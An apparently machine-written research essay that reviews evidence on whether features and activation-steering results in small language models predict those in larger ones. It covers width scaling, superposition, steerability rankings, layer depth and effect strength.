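The theoretical case for prediction comes from the study of very wide networks. Some properties of a network approach fixed values as its width grows, much as the average of dice rolls does with more rolls. If the features a network learns also converge, those of a moderately wide model could be used to predict those of a wider one.

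Whether networks still learn features in the infinite-width limit depends on the parameterisation, the rule for how the initial weights and the learning rate change with width. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) shows that they don't under the standard rule. A neuron adds up n inputs. If its weights are random and of size about 1/√n, most of the terms cancel and the sum stays near 1. But training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up, and the learning rate has to shrink as 1/n to keep the output from growing with width. At that rate, a hidden neuron's activation changes by at most about 1/√n during training. In the limit it doesn't change at all, and the features remain essentially random. Networks of finite width do learn features under this rule, but the theory gives no reason to expect that different widths learn them to the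 same extent.

Yang and Hu's alternative, the maximal update parameterisation (μP), reduces the initial output weights from about 1/√n to 1/n for a network of width n. Hidden activations can then change by a similar amount at every width, and as the width grows, the network approaches a limit in which it still learns features. Yang and Hu computed this limit for word embeddings and for recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. On both tasks, finite networks came closer to the limit's performance as they got wider.

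At large width, each coordinate of the state behaves like an independent draw from a common distribution. The individual coordinates remain unpredictable, but averages over them become stable, so the dot product of the states on two inputs, divided by the width, approaches a fixed number. A small model could then predict all the similarities between inputs in the larger model, up to a scale factor.

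That would reveal a lot about steering. A difference-of-means vector is a weighted sum of states, so the table determines its length relative to the states and its angle with any other such vector. For example, we could learn from the small model whether adding the politeness vector to the large model would also push the large model's states along its refusal vector.

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested how close real networks come to this ideal. They trained image classifiers and transformers at many widths under μP. Networks that were wide enough had nearly the same loss, gave the correct answer nearly the same score on individual test examples, and had similar representations and attention patterns. A width of 128 was enough for the small photographs in CIFAR-5m. The harder image collection ImageNet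 needed about 512, and a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles from Wikitext-103 needed about 4,000.

On ImageNet and text, narrow networks matched wide ones early in training and then fell behind, the narrowest first. Part of the difference was random, and averaging the outputs of networks with different seeds removed that part. But an average of many narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one, so narrow networks are not just noisy copies of wide ones. In simpler cases that Vyas and colleagues could analyse, narrower networks had more of the task on components that train slowly.

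Language models go beyond the conditions of these experiments. Wikitext-103 has about 100 million tokens, while the Pythia models trained on 300 billion, which leaves far more time for differences to build up. Vyas and colleagues caution that their result assumes training time stays fixed as width grows. Models in the same family usually differ in depth too, as Gemma-2-2B and 9B do. Some of the evidence for similar representations also comes from CKA, a similarity measure that can stay high when small components differ. The theory is more convincing for a network's dominant structure than for rare features.

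### Why a wider model may contain more

One argument against prediction is that a narrow model has limited room for features. In one of Elhage and colleagues' toy models of superposition, a network has to store five features in two dimensions. If the features are active most of the time, it stores only the two most important. If each is absent from 80% of inputs, it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon, with some interference between them.

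A wider model might therefore store features that a narrower one drops, or store the same features with less interference. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies both cases in a similar toy model.

In the first case, called weak superposition, a model of width m stores roughly the m most frequent features. With the widths of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 1,280 of the larger model's features (36%) would be missing from the smaller one, so studying the smaller model could not reveal them.

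In strong superposition, every feature has a direction, and the squared overlap between two directions is typically about 1/m, where m is the model's width. If 100 features are active at strength 1, a reading of another, inactive feature will be off by about √(100/m), which is 0.21 at the smaller Gemma model's width of 2,304 and 0.17 at the larger model's 3,584. The larger model has the same features with less interference between them, so a forecast from the smaller model would work. But in the toy model, only about m²/2 features can have overlaps this small, which is 2.7 million at the smaller width and 6.4 million at the larger. Rarer features have to overlap more.

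Liu and colleagues found signs of strong superposition in the output heads of four model families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlap between the tokens' vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the 1/m that the toy model predicts.

This helps with prediction only if other features behave like tokens. Every model has an output vector for each token in its vocabulary, however narrow the model is, but a small model need not represent a feature such as sarcasm. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, adds that measurements of the output head don't show how the rest of the network reduces the loss.

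A small model may also lack a feature because its layers can't compute it, even if it has room to store it. This could be one reason why many semantic features failed to transfer between models. Liu and colleagues expect this kind of limit to depend on depth. They note that models above about 70 billion parameters seem to grow mainly by adding layers, so arguments about width may matter less for the largest models.

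Elhage and colleagues provisionally define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular, but if we accept it, anyone who claims to have found a feature in a small model is also predicting that a sufficiently large one would dedicate a neuron to it.

### Which concepts will be easy to steer?

Forecasts of rankings, such as which behaviours are easiest to steer, have done best so far. Tan and colleagues built steering vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's opinions and tendencies. For each set, they measured how steeply the score of the answer showing the behaviour rose with the strength of the vector. These slopes had a rank correlation of 0.77 between Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. On prompts with added instructions, such as one discouraging the behaviour,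 the correlation was 0.59.

The researchers conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, which would make it easy to predict. The explanation may be mundane, since both models answered the same questions in the same format, and a badly written set would produce a weak vector in either. Results also varied a lot around the averages, and for several behaviours the vector moved the model in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions.

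*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) comes closer to forecasting what a large model contains from a small one. The method uses the logit lens, which applies a model's output head to an intermediate state to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. For each layer, the method measures the share of prompts for which that token is the right answer, and a concept's score is the highest share across layers. Billa computed this score for 25 pairs of answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "solid" and "liquid".

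Scores from Qwen2.5-1.5B predicted how much steering would raise the probability of the target word in larger models, with rank correlations of 0.88 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B. The larger models' own scores had correlations of 0.90 and 0.91, so looking inside them improved the prediction only slightly.

Some of this success is easy to achieve, because separating concepts that barely respond to steering from those that do is enough to produce a high correlation. In Gemma-2-2B, nine of the 25 pairs, including "ancient" and "modern", scored below 0.02, and steering had almost no effect on them. Among pairs that scored above 0.1, the correlation between Gemma's scores and its own steering effects was only 0.52, compared with 0.86 for all pairs. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation among pairs above 0.1 was still 0.93. The correlations from small to large models include the concepts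 that barely respond to steering.

A good baseline would be the small model's ordinary accuracy on the same prompts, which Billa found tracks the score. If the same questions are easy for all models, accuracy alone might predict steering nearly as well as the score does, without anyone having to look inside either model.

### Where in the network?

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered three sizes of Llama 2 towards and away from refusal. The effect peaked about 40% of the way through the network. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. The best layer was about 80% of the way through at every size. Billa also had to steer late in Gemma-2-2B, where adding a "Paris" vector at the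 middle layer changed nothing, but adding it at layer 22 of 26 made the model place Big Ben in Paris.

Within a family and for one kind of vector, relative depth looks predictable. A forecast from the smallest Qwen3 model would have been about right for the 14B model, while guessing the middle layer would have been off by 30% of the network's depth. But the depth predicted for a refusal vector would be wrong for a Paris vector. Both Wu and colleagues and Billa measure the effect on the next token, which may favour late layers because they act on it most directly. Refusing a request probably requires more of the network. Circuits are even less predictable, because the most important attention head for one task can move from the last layer to the first between two sizes of the same family.

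### How strong will the effect be?

Here the evidence conflicts. Ali and colleagues found that steering became weaker with size, and fitted the curve

effect = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42N)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. This gives 0.208 for the 7B model, 0.091 for the 13B and 0.081 for the 70B. Three adjustable numbers can fit three data points closely whatever the real relationship is, so the fit tells us little about larger models.

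The curve shows how easily a forecast of strength can go wrong. If we treat its values as data, a power law through the 7B and 13B results predicts an effect of about 0.01 at 70B, where the curve's value is 0.081. Assuming no change from 13B gives 0.091, which is much closer.

*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) also found better results with smaller models. It scored steered text by a combination of success, coherence and diversity. OLMo-7B did significantly better than OLMo-32B in eight of 16 comparisons and significantly worse in two. In Billa's Pythia experiments, however, the average effect rose from 0.011 at 160 million parameters to 0.037 at 6.9 billion, but the 410M model had already reached 0.038.

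Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, used difference-of-means vectors to steer models towards English while they answered questions in other languages. Accuracy improved most in the smaller Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. The researchers suggest that the larger models had little room to improve, or that their representations had become less linear. These explanations lead to different forecasts for large models. Steering might still work well on harder questions if the first is right, but no simple vector would work well if the second is.

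Wu and colleagues show that a trend can also come from the choice of measurements. In their first analysis, they added each concept's vector at the same raw strength and relative depth in every Qwen3 model, and steering seemed to improve steadily with size. But the vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the length of the model's state, with no clear relation to size, so the interventions were not comparable across models.

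They then set the strength as a share of the state's length and required three things for a concept to pass: its vector had to favour the target word over a control word, the control word's vector had to do the opposite, and random vectors had to do neither. With the layer and strength fixed in advance, steering now seemed to get worse with size. When they chose both separately for each model, using other concepts, no clear trend remained:

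| Qwen3 model | Concepts that pass, fixed layer and strength | Concepts that pass, settings chosen for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% |
| 4B | 25% | 79% |
| 8B | 50% | 79% |
| 14B | 25% | 75% |

The two columns use different sets of concepts, so only the trends are comparable. Wu and colleagues' main measure is how much steering raises the log-probability of the target word relative to the control word. It rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. Over the 4.5 doublings from 0.6B to 14B, that interval corresponds to anything from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3. The effect was 4.9 in Qwen3-32B and 22.9 in Gemma-2-27B. The search for the best settings was coarser in these large models, but the gap between them suggests that a small model from one family would be a poor guide to how strongly steering affects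 a large model from another.

The same problem may affect the studies that found a decline. Lim and colleagues, for example, compare model sizes at the same multiplier. Until researchers agree on units, anyone forecasting strength has to specify the layer, the length of the vector relative to the state, and the measure of success.

### When larger models work differently

A forecast can also fail because the larger model organises its representations differently. Lim and colleagues used the logit lens to test whether a model's intermediate states were closer to the English answers or to the answers in the language of the question. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and 9B, they were closer to the English answers. In the 27B model, they were closer to the answers in the language of the question from layer 22 of 46 onwards, which a forecast based on the two smaller models would probably have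 missed.

How linearly a model represents concepts may change with its size. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* that directions separating true from false statements became clearer in larger models. Similarly, in Billa's Pythia results, five of 23 concepts scored above 0.1 in the smallest model and nine did in the largest. A direction's presence in a small model therefore seems to be a safer basis for predicting its presence in a large one than its absence is for predicting its absence.

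One pattern in SAE features does hold over a wide range of sizes. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, recorded which features were active at the end of a sentence, changed the sentence, and divided the number of features active both times by the number active at least once. The averages for Gemma-3-27B were:

| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin script | 0.73 |
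| An English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 |
| The same sentence in Serbian and Russian | 0.50 |
| An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

Karne reports that the pattern also holds in the 12B and 1B versions of Gemma 3, and broadly in Llama-3.1-8B. The method compares each model only with itself, so it doesn't require matching features between models. Karne started with the largest model, so this was not a forecast, but a researcher could have studied the 1B model first and predicted the results for the 27B model. She would have to predict the actual values to show much skill, because anyone could guess that two sentences have less in common when the script, language and wording all differ.

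### Forecasts for frontier models

Few of these studies include models close in size to the largest ones. Billa's forecasts stop at 8 billion parameters, and Tan and colleagues' comparison stops at 14 billion. Karne's largest model has 27 billion, and Lim and colleagues' has 32 billion. The studies of steering strength reach 70 to 72 billion, but Wu and colleagues limit their conclusion about trends to models of up to 14 billion parameters.

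Billa cites work at Anthropic that found linear directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and changed the model's behaviour by steering along them. Results from small models would have suggested that such directions exist. But to count this as a successful forecast, we would need a list of emotions drawn up in advance and the number that turned out to have no such direction.

Outside researchers could make such forecasts without access to the large model. They could use open models to rank 50 concepts by how easy they should be to steer in the large model, publish the ranking with a baseline, and ask its developer to test it. The developer would need to release only the score, not the model's weights or activations. Sadeghi and Becker set their success criteria in advance when they transferred vectors between models of similar size, and the same practice would work for forecasts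 across sizes.
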